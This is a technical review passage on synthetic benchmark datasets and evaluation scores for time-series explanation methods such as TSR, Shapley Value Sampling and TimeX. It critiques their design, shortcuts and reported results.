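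Ismail and colleagues tested whether the data or the networks were responsible by giving the same series to an ordinary image network as pictures. Its gradients were highest on the cells that contained evidence, while the TCN's were biased towards whole time steps. They also rearranged the MNIST digits into one channel of 784 steps, two channels of 392 steps, or 28 channels of 28 steps. The TCN's maps were readable for the single channel and harder to interpret for two or more. They suggest that these networks mix up the time and channel axes, but leave the exact mechanism open. One NeurIPS reviewer found the comparison with the image network convincing evidence of a problem specific to time-series models. Another expected noisy maps from recurrent networks anyway, because their gradients tend to vanish over long sequences.

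Another possible reason is that the maps were right. Suppose the middle box covers 30 channels for 30 steps, which is 900 cells, or 36% of the total. A model that adds up only those cells gets an average total of ±900 with a standard deviation of 30, so each class lies 30 standard deviations from the threshold. A model that adds up all 50 channels during the same 30 steps includes another 600 cells of noise. This raises the standard deviation to 38.7, but each class is still 23 standard deviations from the threshold. Neither model makes mistakes, so training barely favors the first over the second. If the TCN learned something like the second, a map that highlights every channel at the right time steps describes it correctly.

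Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need all the informative cells. Using cells that carry no information is a separate problem, which they could have tested for by shifting one of the channels outside the box and checking whether the output changed. Without such a test, the 2020 results show that the maps disagreed with the mask, but not how much of the disagreement was due to the explanation methods.

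### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

As a remedy, Ismail and colleagues proposed Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), which works on top of any existing explanation method. It treats time steps and channels separately:

1. Compute the ordinary attributions for the series.
2. Set all channels at one time step to zero, recompute the attributions, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. The sum is the score of that time step. Repeat for every step.
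3. For each time step whose score exceeds a threshold α, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way to get the channel's score. All other steps get a channel score of zero.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the new attribution of each cell.

Step 3 of the algorithm in the supplement sets a single cell to zero, while the version in the main paper sets the channel to zero at every time step. The difference matters when separate events occur on different channels. If the evidence is on channel 1 early in the series and on channel 2 late, the main paper's version gives both channels a high score at both times, so it marks four places instead of two. A test with a single rectangular box never reveals this fault, because a box is the product of a set of time steps and a set of channels.

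Ismail and colleagues compared TSR with three ordinary methods on the TCN. For each box, the table's first column gives the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better). The second gives the area under the curve of accuracy during masking (lower is better, because accuracy falls sooner). DeepSHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines.

| Method | Middle box, precision-recall | Middle box, accuracy | Moving box, precision-recall | Moving box, accuracy |
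|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
| Gradient with TSR | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

The gradient with TSR ranks first in every column. On the middle box, TSR raises the area under the precision curve from 0.328 to 0.381, but the area under the recall curve only from 0.457 to 0.471. This fits the method's purpose of removing channels that the ordinary map highlights by mistake. Both gains are larger on the moving box, where the precision area rises from 0.229 to 0.326 and the recall area from 0.394 to 0.456.

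If the table refers to normal-sized boxes, as their names suggest, the plain gradient's precision on the middle box is no better than chance, and TSR's is only slightly better. A random ranking has a precision roughly equal to the share of cells with evidence, which is over 0.35 for a box of that size. On the moving box, the area under the plain gradient's accuracy curve is 95.35, so removing the cells with the highest gradients hardly lowers the model's accuracy. This would be expected if the model uses cells from across the input and doesn't locate the box.

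TSR also works only if the attributions change when the input changes. If a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, as in the averaging rule above, its gradient is the same for every series. Setting cells to zero then leaves the gradient unchanged, so all the scores are zero and TSR produces a blank map. Ismail and colleagues found that TSR did not improve SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, a Shapley-based method that also adds noise to the input. They suspect that SmoothGrad's gradients are too noisy to be a suitable starting point.

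The method also requires a lot of computation. If every time step passes the threshold, a series of 50 steps and 50 channels requires 50 + 50 × 50 = 2,550 attribution calculations instead of one. If only a tenth of the steps pass, the number falls to 300. A faster variant scores each time step and each channel just once, which takes 100 calculations but always has the problem with separate events. Ismail and colleagues suggest a high threshold for tasks such as anomaly detection, where few time steps matter. They offer little help with choosing a threshold for other tasks, as a NeurIPS reviewer complained.

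### The same recipe in XTSC-Bench

*XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) combines the same method of generating data with trained models and evaluation measures. It contains 60 datasets with one channel and 60 with 50 channels, all 50 time steps long. The main text names the same seven backgrounds as the 2020 paper, but the appendix gives formulas for only six, leaving out Gaussian processes. Combining six backgrounds with ten patterns gives the 60 datasets of each kind.

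Each dataset comes with a convolutional network and a small LSTM. Höllig and colleagues evaluated explanations only for models that were more than 90% accurate. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and occlusion, each with and without TSR. They also tested LEFTIST, which adapts LIME to time series, and two methods that explain a prediction by altering the series until the model's prediction changes.

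None of them did better than the two baselines, plain gradient and occlusion, and no method was best overall. TSR did not work as well as it had before. The methods did slightly better without it on one of the two localisation scores, the share of the highest-ranked cells that lie inside the mask. On the other score, the share of the total attribution that lies inside the mask, TSR helped the gradient on single-channel data and made Gradient SHAP worse. The type of network made little difference on most measures, except that on data with 50 channels, gradient-based methods without TSR located the evidence slightly better in the convolutional network than in the LSTM.

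All methods located the evidence less well as it covered fewer cells, from the normal box to the small box to the rare patterns. At least part of this decline occurs because even a random map scores lower when the evidence covers fewer cells. It puts about 35% of its highest-ranked cells inside a mask that covers 35% of the series, but less than 5% inside the mask of a rare pattern. The same score can therefore be poor on one pattern and good on another, and the benchmark's main comparison hides this by averaging scores over all patterns.

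In the single-channel datasets, the 90% filter removes any model that relies on the overall average, but only if the box is small and fixed. Höllig and colleagues do not discuss this advantage. With only 50 cells of independent noise, the average has a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.02. If the constant is again 1, a box of four steps moves the average by just 0.08, and the sign of the average gives 71% accuracy. A model that uses only those four steps can reach 98%. The models that pass the filter must therefore have learned where the box is. If the box covers 35% of the steps, the average alone gives about 99% accuracy. If the box is small but moves, a model cannot use the same four steps each time, and many models will probably fail the filter.

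Some of the ten patterns, such as evidence on a few channels out of many, need more than one channel, so Höllig and colleagues left them out of their single-channel results. They also compared replacement values in a perturbation test. Values drawn uniformly at random gave, on average, results similar to those drawn from the true background process, so they recommend uniformly random values for real recordings, where that process is unknown. However, they found this similarity on synthetic data, and a strongly correlated recording could behave differently.

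### Defining a dataset with xaitimesynth

The two benchmarks consist of fixed patterns with a constant shift. Baer's xaitimesynth package lets users combine backgrounds and patterns of their choice. It offers Gaussian and uniform noise, red noise (in which slow fluctuations dominate), random walks, seasonal waves and trends as backgrounds, and peaks, troughs and smooth pulses as patterns. Any of them can serve in either role, so a short stretch of random walk could be the pattern in a background of noise. Users can also supply their own functions. On data with several channels, each channel can have its own background and pattern, and users can choose whether the pattern windows align across channels.

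The example with a pulse in one class and an oscillation in the other takes only a few lines to define. The user sets the length to 100 time steps and turns on z-score normalisation, which rescales values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first class is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a pulse of height 3 that occupies 30% of the steps at a random position. The second class has the same kind of noise, plus a wave of amplitude 3 that repeats every ten steps, also for 30% of the series. The user then generates 200 training series with random seed 42 and 50 test series with seed 43.

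The definition is short enough that a user can spot the problems described in the previous section, a cue in the average and a leak through rescaling, before generating any data. The user could avoid both by turning normalisation off and planting a rising and a falling ramp instead, which may require a custom function.

The package also includes a ready-made dataset with a similar contrast. According to xaitimesynth's *Datasets* page, it recreates Cylinder-Bell-Funnel, a classic benchmark for time-series classification, with a mask for every series. By default it makes 300 series of 128 steps, in three classes that differ only inside a randomly placed window. The cylinder is a flat plateau, the bell rises gradually and then drops, and the funnel jumps up and then declines gradually. Bells and funnels contain the same values in opposite order, so the average cannot separate them. The cylinder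 encloses about twice as much area, so its average is enough to identify it. Researchers who want to test for order in time can therefore look at the results for bells and funnels separately from those for cylinders.

### Other available software

Peter and colleagues searched GitHub in December 2025, before Baer described xaitimesynth. Of the 589 projects left after removing duplicates, six met their criteria for tools that explain time-series classifiers. Three of the six come with datasets. Two of these, XTSC-Bench and time_interpret, have datasets with a known answer. The third, TSInterpret, gives access to two public archives of 128 and 30 datasets, which are useful for training models but have no masks.

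In its text, the review lists XTSC-Bench as the supplier of the 2020 data, but its table lists the same six backgrounds under time_interpret. The text matches Höllig and colleagues' own description of XTSC-Bench. XTSC-Bench is convenient because it includes trained models, but it was last updated in October 2023, and users have to install it from a local copy of the code. Ismail and colleagues' original code is also public and can run the entire 2020 benchmark.

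According to Baer's own comparison of packages, time_interpret has no synthetic time series, but its documentation, under the module name tint, describes a synthetic dataset called Arma, which includes the true attributions and a function that serves as the model. Both can be true if Baer means a tool for designing new datasets, which time_interpret does not offer. time_interpret is a reasonable option for anyone who only needs existing data with a known answer. According to the review, its developers were still updating it in September 2025.

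## A dataset whose label depends on two frequencies

In a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Turbé and colleagues raised two objections to the box datasets of 2020. The average reveals the label, and scoring against the mask assumes that a network uses the whole box and nothing else. They created a new dataset to address the first objection and addressed the second by not scoring against a mask.

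### Building one series

Each series has six channels and 500 time steps, which are 2 milliseconds apart and so cover one second. The recipe has four steps:

1. Fill every channel with a slow sine wave of amplitude 0.5 and a random frequency between 2 and 5 hertz.
2. Pick two channels at random. In each, add a faster sine wave that lasts 100 steps and starts at a random position. Draw the frequencies of these two bursts, f1 and f2, from the whole numbers between 10 and 50.
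3. In each of the other four channels, add a square wave of 10 to 50 hertz with a probability of one half. The square waves are distractors and don't affect the label.
4. Set the label to 1 if f1 + f2 is at least 60, and to 0 otherwise.

For example, channel 2 might contain a 22-hertz burst and channel 6 a 41-hertz burst. The frequencies sum to 63 hertz, so the label is 1. Each burst lasts a fifth of a second, or 4.4 cycles of the first wave and 8.2 of the second. The ground-truth mask covers 100 steps on each of the two channels, or 200 of 3,000 cells (6.7%).

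Turbé and colleagues chose the threshold of 60 to balance the classes. If both 10 and 50 are possible frequencies, there are 41 × 41 = 1,681 equally likely pairs, and 861 of them (51.2%) add up to at least 60. But many random-number functions leave out the upper limit. Without 50, there are 1,600 pairs, and 780 of them (48.8%) reach the threshold. The accuracy, precision and recall they report on test data imply that about 49% of the series belong to class 1, which fits the second case better. The difference hardly matters for training, but anyone rebuilding the dataset should check how the code draws the frequencies.

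This dataset lacks the static cues of the box data. Over two or more cycles, a sine wave has a mean close to zero and almost the same variance at any frequency, so the bursts change the mean and variance about equally in both classes. A fixed map that rates each step by how often it belongs to a burst also scores lower here than on the bump dataset, about 0.60 compared with 0.68 on the same measure, because the evidence moves between channels as well as in time.

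A network could still solve the task without recognising a wave, by adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring values. This sum estimates the vertical distance the signal covers. A sine wave of height 1 covers a distance of 4 per cycle (up 1, down 2 and up 1 again), so a burst of f hertz covers about 0.8f in a fifth of a second, and the label is 1 if the two bursts together cover at least 48. A square wave of the same height also covers 4 per cycle, so the sum over all channels would be misleading, and the network has to tell square waves from sine waves. This is a good reason to include the square waves as distractors, but it also makes them possible suppressors. A network that measures the total distance and subtracts the part due to square waves uses cells outside the mask.

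Because the frequencies are added, a network that uses only one burst can still be right 75% of the time. In the two-ramp design suggested earlier, the label depends on whether the ramps' directions agree, so it is harder to predict from one ramp alone.

Test accuracy was 95.8% for a convolutional network (CNN), 92.9% for a transformer and 94.2% for a bidirectional LSTM (Bi-LSTM), which reads the series forwards and backwards. Most of the errors may come from sums close to the threshold. A network that could not tell sums of 58 and 59 from sums of 60 and 61 would have to guess for 9.5% of the pairs, and would get about 4.8% of all series wrong. Dataset makers could leave these sums out to make the task easier. They can also adjust the number of channels, the length of the series and the class balance.

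### Why the mask plays no part in the ranking

The second objection also applies to the new dataset, because the bursts contain far more evidence than a network needs. The recipe adds no noise, so six consecutive values are in principle enough to calculate the frequencies of two overlapping sine waves. Each unit in the CNN's last convolutional layer covers 31 steps, and a 100-step burst contains 70 stretches of that length, any of which the network could use.

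An early version of the work, *InterpretTime* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022), scored maps both ways. It used different synthetic data, generated from chaotic dynamical systems, and in two of its three datasets white noise replaced parts of the series. An imaginary expert who knew that the noise was useless would mark those parts 0 and the rest 1. For the Bi-LSTM on one of these datasets, the plain gradient agreed best with the expert (0.916) but came fifth of six in a perturbation test (0.539). Shapley Value Sampling came first in the perturbation test (0.825) and fifth on agreement (0.886). The two agreement scores were close, so the reversal is smaller than the ranks suggest, but agreement with the expert was still a poor guide to what changed the network's output.

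Turbé and colleagues concluded that a network may use the same data differently from a human expert. They ranked methods by perturbation to find which map was closest to what the network had used.

### Retraining, or training with corruption from the start

Perturbation brings back the problem of distribution shift. Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim proposed a well-known remedy for images in 2019, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). A researcher computes attributions for every training and test example, replaces the highest-ranked values in all of them, trains a new network on the altered data, and measures how far its performance falls below the original network's. Because the new network is trained on altered examples, the altered test examples resemble its training data.

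The new network also differs from the one being explained. Turbé and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained networks resemble each other only if their training data come from the same distribution, and ROAR changes the distribution. Suppose a network uses the first half of each burst and an explanation correctly marks those 50 steps. ROAR deletes them, the new network learns to use the other half, and accuracy hardly falls. The correct explanation gets a bad score because the data were redundant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

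ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Turbé and colleagues test each map at eleven levels, replacing from 5% to 100% of the cells with a positive attribution. To do the same with ROAR for six explanation methods, they would have had to train 66 new networks for each original one.

Instead, they trained each network only once, on series that already contained the random corruption described earlier, in which short blocks of noise cover up to 80% of the series. They based the block lengths and the 80% limit on the attributions they observed. Positive attributions rarely covered more than 80% of a series, and cells with attributions above the median of the positive ones tended to form runs of one to seven steps. Because the perturbation test later fills cells with the same kind of noise, they conclude that the fall in the output cannot come from a distribution shift and is due entirely to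 lost information.

This goes a little too far, because the networks learned to handle noise in random places, while the test puts it where the attributions are highest. Even at 80% random corruption, about 20 steps of each burst survive on average. With a good explanation map, the test erases nearly a whole burst and leaves the rest of the series intact, and such a series would almost never have appeared in training. Training with corruption is still an improvement over testing an ordinary network, because it exposes the networks to the noise itself, but some distribution shift remains.

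### The two scores

Let S(X) be the probability that the network gives the explained class for the original series, and S(X′) the probability after some cells have become noise. The relative drop is

D = (S(X) − S(X′)) / S(X).

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45, D is 0.5. The test replaces the cells that have positive attributions, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest. Each order gives a curve of D against the share of all cells replaced.

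The first score is the area T under the curve that starts with the highest attributions. Methods differ in how many cells they give a positive attribution, so the curves end at different points. Turbé and colleagues extend each curve to 100% of the cells, holding D at its final value. A method therefore scores well if few cells are enough to cause a large drop. If D rises steadily to 0.9 over the first 5% of cells and stays there, the area is 0.88. If the same rise is spread over the first half of the cells, the area is 0.68.

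The second score also uses the area B under the other curve, which should be small, because replacing unimportant cells should change little:

F1 = T(1 − B) / (T + (1 − B)).

Turbé and colleagues describe this as a harmonic mean, but the harmonic mean of two numbers a and b is 2ab/(a + b). The printed formula lacks the 2, so F1 cannot exceed 0.5 even for a perfect map. The best published value, 0.303, therefore looks poor to anyone used to F1 scores that go up to 1, though the missing 2 doesn't affect the ranking.

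The published F1 values also don't seem to use the extended curve. For KernelSHAP with the CNN on ECGs, F1 is −0.006 although T is 0.025. The formula cannot give a negative result when T is positive and B is below 1. The F1 score probably uses the area without the extension as T, though averaging F1 over individual series could have a similar effect. Anyone who reimplements the scores should try to reproduce a published value first.

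D can also reach values that a loss of information cannot explain. Suppose a network has lost all information about the label and gives class 1 a probability of q for every series. Series from class 1 then score q, and series from class 0 score 1 − q. If the classes are equally frequent, the average score is 0.5, so D should level off at about 0.5. For the transformer on the synthetic data, two methods reach an area of 0.943, so the replacements must have pushed the network towards the opposite class.

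This can happen because the test replaces only cells with positive attributions. In a series with bursts of 45 and 20 hertz, which add up to 65, the fast burst is evidence for class 1 and the slow one is evidence against it, so a good method gives the slow burst negative attributions. The test then erases only the fast burst, and the network predicts class 0. A map that marked both bursts as positive would match the ground-truth mask better and get a lower perturbation score. An unequal mix of classes among the tested series could also raise D if the network predicts one class by default. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* does not break the scores down by class, and *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) describes how class affects such tests as an unexplored question.

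### Results for six methods

Turbé and colleagues applied six methods to the three kinds of network on three datasets: the synthetic one, FordA and a collection of ECGs. FordA contains single-channel recordings from part of a car, and the task is to detect a specific anomaly. They reduced each ECG to one average heartbeat per lead, and the task is to detect right bundle branch block. The table gives the area T, where higher is better.

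| Method | Bi-LSTM, synthetic | Bi-LSTM, FordA | Bi-LSTM, ECG | CNN, synthetic | CNN, FordA | CNN, ECG | Transformer, synthetic | Transformer, FordA | Transformer, ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.554 | 0.380 | 0.348 | 0.757 | 0.499 | 0.341 | 0.943 | 0.650 | 0.619 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.480 | 0.364 | 0.326 | 0.659 | 0.485 | 0.313 | 0.929 | 0.438 | 0.581 |
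| Gradient SHAP | 0.392 | 0.283 | 0.262 | 0.673 | 0.419 | 0.357 | 0.943 | 0.382 | 0.584 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.439 | 0.296 | 0.156 | 0.717 | 0.487 | 0.465 | 0.800 | 0.330 | 0.539 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.248 | 0.165 | 0.626 | 0.483 | 0.280 | 0.652 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.207 | 0.099 | 0.335 | 0.247 | 0.025 | 0.362 | 0.272 | 0.150 |
| Random attributions | 0.302 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 0.312 | 0.214 | 0.047 | 0.407 | 0.248 | 0.156 |

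Each column needs to be compared with its own last row, because networks react differently to noise in random places. The random area is 0.407 for the transformer on the synthetic data but only 0.047 for the CNN on ECGs. The networks also differ in accuracy. The Bi-LSTM was right only 77% of the time on FordA, so its explanations are a weaker basis for comparing methods.

Shapley Value Sampling is first or tied for first in eight of the nine columns. The exception is the CNN on ECGs, where DeepSHAP leads by a wide margin. Turbé and colleagues write that Shapley Value Sampling ranks best on both scores, but for the CNN, DeepSHAP ranks first by F1 on all three datasets. The choice of method should therefore depend on the network, as well as on speed. Shapley Value Sampling was the slowest of the six methods because revealing 3,000 cells one at a time takes 3,000 runs of the network for a single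 random order. Among the faster methods, the results favour Integrated Gradients for the Bi-LSTM and DeepSHAP for the CNN. For the transformer, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP are about equally good.

KernelSHAP ranks last among the six methods in every column and below random attributions in four. This contradicts the article's statement that replacing the highest-ranked cells always lowers the score more than replacing random ones. The reason may be the number of cells, since KernelSHAP fits one regression coefficient per cell, and a regression with 3,000 coefficients is not well determined unless the network has processed several thousand partly hidden versions of the series. In theory, KernelSHAP and Shapley Value Sampling estimate the same values, so their positions at opposite ends of the table must come from how well they approximate those values.

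Shapley Value Sampling may benefit, as occlusion would, from replacing cells like the test does. But KernelSHAP also replaces cells and does not score well, so this similarity is not enough for a good score.

### A ranking, but not a share of the prediction

All six methods aim to split the output into contributions that add up. Turbé and colleagues used two quantities to test whether a cell with an attribution of 0.1 accounts for a tenth of an output of 1. The first is the share of the total positive attribution that belongs to the replaced cells. The second is the drop in the output after replacing those cells, divided by the drop after replacing every cell with a positive attribution.

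The two quantities should be equal if replacing a cell lowers the output by exactly its attribution. The output is then P + M + c, where P is the sum of the positive attributions, M the sum of the negative ones and c a constant. Replacing all the positive cells leaves M + c, a drop of P. Replacing cells whose attributions add up to p leaves P − p + M + c, a drop of p. Both quantities are therefore p/P, and plotting the second against the first should give a straight line from 0 to 1. A curve above this line means the method underestimated the effect of the cells replaced so far, and a curve below it means an overestimate.

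No method followed the line on any of the networks, and the deviations varied between networks and datasets. Turbé and colleagues conclude that attributions are mainly useful for ranking cells. A cell with an attribution of 0.1 matters more than one with 0.05, but does not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction.

That is sound advice for reading a heatmap, but the deviations are not necessarily errors in the methods. Attributions can add up to the full output even if removing a cell doesn't lower the output by that cell's attribution. In the earlier example of a model that needs only one of two copies of a bump, Shapley values give each copy 1/2. Removing one copy takes away half of the attribution but leaves the output at 1, and removing the other lowers it to 0. The curve therefore runs far below the line, even though the attributions are correct Shapley values. A network that turns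 its evidence into a probability will often behave like this, because strong evidence has little further effect once the probability is near 1. The test also replaces removed values with noise, while most of the methods compare the series with the dataset's average at each time step.

### Do synthetic results carry over to real recordings?

Turbé and colleagues found the results on the synthetic data consistent with those on FordA and the ECGs, and call the dataset a "good proxy for real-world classification tasks". They do not put a number on the agreement, but the table allows it. The Spearman rank correlation compares two orders of the same methods and is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. For the area T and the six methods, without the random attributions, it comes to:

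| Network | Synthetic and FordA | Synthetic and ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| CNN | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Transformer | 0.90 | 0.99 |

These correlations are high, but with only six methods, two unrelated rankings would correlate at 0.83 or more 2.9% of the time (in 21 of 720 possible orderings). Much of the agreement also comes from KernelSHAP, which ranks last everywhere. Without it, all three correlations of 0.83 fall to 0.70, and two unrelated rankings of five methods would correlate at 0.70 or more 12% of the time. The six correlations also aren't independent, because they involve the same methods, and those for one network share the same synthetic ranking.

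A disagreement can matter considerably in practice even at 0.83. Someone who chose a method for the CNN from the synthetic results would pick Shapley Value Sampling, which has an area of 0.341 on the ECGs, compared with 0.465 for DeepSHAP.

Rankings can also change on the same task when the procedure changes. In the 2022 version, Turbé and colleagues tested a CNN on ECGs with right bundle branch block, but without the corrupted training and with a slightly different score. Of the five methods common to both versions, Gradient SHAP ranked fourth in 2022 and first in 2023. According to *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, a later study extended their framework by averaging over several kinds of replacement and applying them to chunks of the series, which should make rankings depend less on any single choice.

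None of these correlations use the known positions of the planted bursts, because the scores on the synthetic data come from the same perturbation test as those on the real recordings. The agreement suggests that the perturbation test ranks methods similarly on different data. The article contains no localisation scores, so we still don't know whether a method that locates the bursts well would also explain an ECG classifier well.

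Other researchers could calculate them fairly easily. The public archive *Dataset* (2023) contains the synthetic series, the trained networks and the attributions from all the methods. Researchers would only need to add the position of each burst, which they could recover from the series if the archive doesn't list it.

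## Datasets with planted shapes, and the methods ranked on them

Turbé and colleagues know where the evidence lies in their synthetic series but don't use its location to rank methods. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an explanation method called TimeX and four datasets on which researchers do rank explanation methods, by localisation score. Later papers have used these datasets to show that a newer method is better.

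| Dataset | Channels and steps | Planted evidence | What determines the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 1 × 50 | Spikes at regular intervals | Direction of the spikes (up or down) and the interval (10 or 17 steps) |
| SeqComb-UV | 1 × 200 | Up to two trends, each 10 to 20 steps long | No trend, two rising, two falling, or one of each |
| SeqComb-MV | 4 × 200 | The same trends, on randomly chosen channels | The same |
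| LowVar | 2 × 200 | One stretch with little variation | The channel it is on and its level (−1.5 or 1.5) |

Each dataset has four classes, with 5,000 series for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The ground-truth mask marks the spikes, trends or quiet stretch, and in the datasets with several channels it marks only the channel that contains them. The background is a NARMA process, which Queen and colleagues spell out as "non-autoregressive moving average". NARMA usually means a non-linear autoregressive process, like the one in the 2020 benchmark, so the public code is a safer source for anyone rebuilding the datasets.

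### The shortcuts each dataset blocks

Queen and colleagues adapted rules from work on graph benchmarks to prevent logical shortcuts. In FreqShapes, spikes in both directions occur at both intervals, so a model that recognises only the direction or only the interval cannot determine the class.

However, the model can tell the two intervals apart without measuring them. If the spikes run through the whole series, 50 steps have room for five spikes at an interval of 10 but only two or three at an interval of 17, so the model can just count the spikes or add up their area, which ignores order in time. A model that does measure the interval needs only two neighbouring spikes, so the others are redundant. It may also recognise the longer interval by the missing spike ten steps after the first, but the mask labels that position as background.

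The single-channel version of SeqComb includes series with one rising and one falling trend. To make one, the generator draws 200 steps of background and picks two windows that don't overlap, say steps 31 to 44 and steps 120 to 137. It inserts the rising trend in one window and the falling trend in the other, adding a wave of random wavelength so that the trends vary between series. The mask has ones at these 14 + 18 = 32 steps and zeros at the other 168.

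The mask records only the position of the evidence, so it would be the same if both trends were rising, or both falling. A series from the class without trends contains only background, so its mask is empty and the localisation score can cover only the other three classes.

Without the empty class, a model could identify the other three by counting rising trends (two, one or none) and never learn what a falling trend looks like. The empty class means it must also tell two falling trends from no trend. But the model still doesn't have to use everything in the mask. It could count the rising trends and look for a falling one only if there are none. It would always be right, but it would ignore the falling trend in the mixed class and need only one of the two in the falling class.

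In SeqComb-MV, the rising trend might be on channel 2 and the falling trend on channel 4. The mask still has 32 ones, but they are now among 800 cells. Ismail and colleagues found in 2020 that maps picked out the right time steps but not the right channels, and this dataset is a good test of that weakness. A map that highlights all four channels at the right steps has a precision of only 25%. The dataset would also reveal the fault in the main paper's version of TSR, which marks four places when two events occur on different channels.

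LowVar is meant to contain evidence that does not stand out. The generator replaces a random stretch of background on one channel with low-variance Gaussian noise. According to Queen and colleagues, a simple change-point detector could not find this stretch. That seems too strong, since a detector that tracks local variance should find it.

The average could also be a shortcut in LowVar, because the level and channel of the stretch determine the class. If the stretch is 15 steps long and the background averages zero, a level of 1.5 raises that channel's average by about 0.11. How much this reveals about the class depends on how much the background's own average varies, which the first leakage check described earlier would show.

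### TimeX, TimeX++ and the first rankings

TimeX trains a network to produce explanations by outputting, for each cell, the probability that it should stay visible. TimeX hides cells accordingly and fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on the partly hidden series. It trains the copy to treat two series as similar when the original classifier does, both in its internal representation and in its predictions. Like Dynamask, TimeX penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring time steps, which suits SeqComb and LowVar, where the evidence lies in unbroken stretches.

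Queen and colleagues compared TimeX with Integrated Gradients, Dynamask and three other methods. WinIT removes windows of time and fills the gaps with a generative model. CoRTX trains a network to approximate Shapley values. SGT + Grad takes the gradients of a classifier trained to rely less on inputs with low gradients, so it explains a slightly different classifier from the other methods.

In *TimeX++*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the copy in TimeX can learn to infer the label from which cells are visible. For example, the network could show the start of the series for one class and the end for another, regardless of where the evidence is, and the copy would learn to tell the classes apart by position. Their method instead generates a complete new series that resembles the training data and requires the original classifier to make the same prediction for it as for the original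 series.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every marked cell ranks above every unmarked cell. The classifier is a transformer. Liu and colleagues report gains over the best earlier method of 10.33% on SeqComb-MV and 8.91% on LowVar, and the two approximate values in the table correspond to these gains.

| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
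|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.7516 ± 0.0032 | 0.5760 ± 0.0022 | 0.3298 ± 0.0015 | 0.8691 ± 0.0035 |
| Dynamask | 0.2201 ± 0.0013 | 0.4421 ± 0.0016 | 0.3136 ± 0.0019 | 0.1391 ± 0.0012 |
| WinIT | 0.5071 ± 0.0021 | 0.4568 ± 0.0017 | 0.2809 ± 0.0018 | 0.1667 ± 0.0015 |
| CoRTX | 0.6978 ± 0.0156 | 0.5643 ± 0.0024 | 0.3629 ± 0.0021 | 0.4983 ± 0.0014 |
| SGT + Grad | 0.5312 ± 0.0019 | 0.5731 ± 0.0021 | 0.4893 ± 0.0005 | 0.3449 ± 0.0010 |
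| TimeX | 0.8324 ± 0.0034 | 0.7124 ± 0.0017 | 0.6878 ± 0.0021 | 0.8673 ± 0.0033 |
| TimeX++ | 0.8905 ± 0.0018 | 0.8468 ± 0.0014 | about 0.76 | about 0.95 |

Scores on LowVar are closest to the maximum. Even Integrated Gradients reaches 0.87, slightly more than TimeX, so the dataset leaves little room to separate good methods. Scores on FreqShapes are nearly as high. SeqComb-MV leaves the most room for improvement and is also the hardest to score well on by chance, since a random ranking would reach only about 0.04, compared with 0.15 on SeqComb-UV. The highest score achievable in practice may be below 1 on all four datasets, because the classifier may not use every marked cell.

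On SeqComb-UV, the area under the recall curve is only 0.338 for TimeX and 0.406 for TimeX++. Queen and colleagues consider recall less important than precision because the evidence is redundant, which is reasonable. But they also criticise Integrated Gradients for marking only isolated points within a trend. A classifier can tell whether a trend rises or falls by comparing a value near its start with one near its end, in which case a map marking only a few isolated points would be correct.

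### Comparing scores across papers

Liu and colleagues apparently copied some of their scores from the 2023 paper by Queen and colleagues. Both papers list an AUPRC of 0.7516 ± 0.0032 for Integrated Gradients on FreqShapes, and the scores for all the other methods from the 2023 paper also match to the fourth decimal, including their error ranges. The agreement is therefore not evidence that separate groups get similar scores when they run the same method on the same datasets, which would have made readers more confident about comparing figures from different papers.

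Later papers repeat the error ranges but describe them differently. Queen and colleagues describe them as standard errors over five folds of cross-validation, where each fold holds out a different part of the data. Liu and colleagues describe the same numbers as standard deviations, but over five folds a standard deviation would be 2.2 times as large as the standard error. For a set of annotated heartbeats that both papers use, a third paper, on a method called ShapeX, repeats the 2023 score for Integrated Gradients and attributes the range to five random seeds.

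*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), an extension of TimeX++, also reuses some earlier results. Its figures for how closely altered series resemble the original data match those from 2024, rounded to three decimals. More usefully, it includes AUPRC scores for TimeX with other classifiers, shown here beside those for the transformer:

| Classifier | TimeX on FreqShapes | TimeX on SeqComb-MV |
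|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.832 ± 0.003 | 0.688 ± 0.002 |
| LSTM | 0.990 ± 0.000 | 0.130 ± 0.002 |
| CNN | 0.749 ± 0.005 | 0.702 ± 0.002 |

When the classifier is the LSTM, TimeX scores almost perfectly on FreqShapes but finds little of the evidence on SeqComb-MV. Replacing the LSTM with a CNN raises the SeqComb-MV score more than fivefold, with the same dataset and explanation method. The LSTM may use the series differently, or it may classify them poorly. In either case, a score is of little use for judging the explanation method unless the classifier is reported with it.

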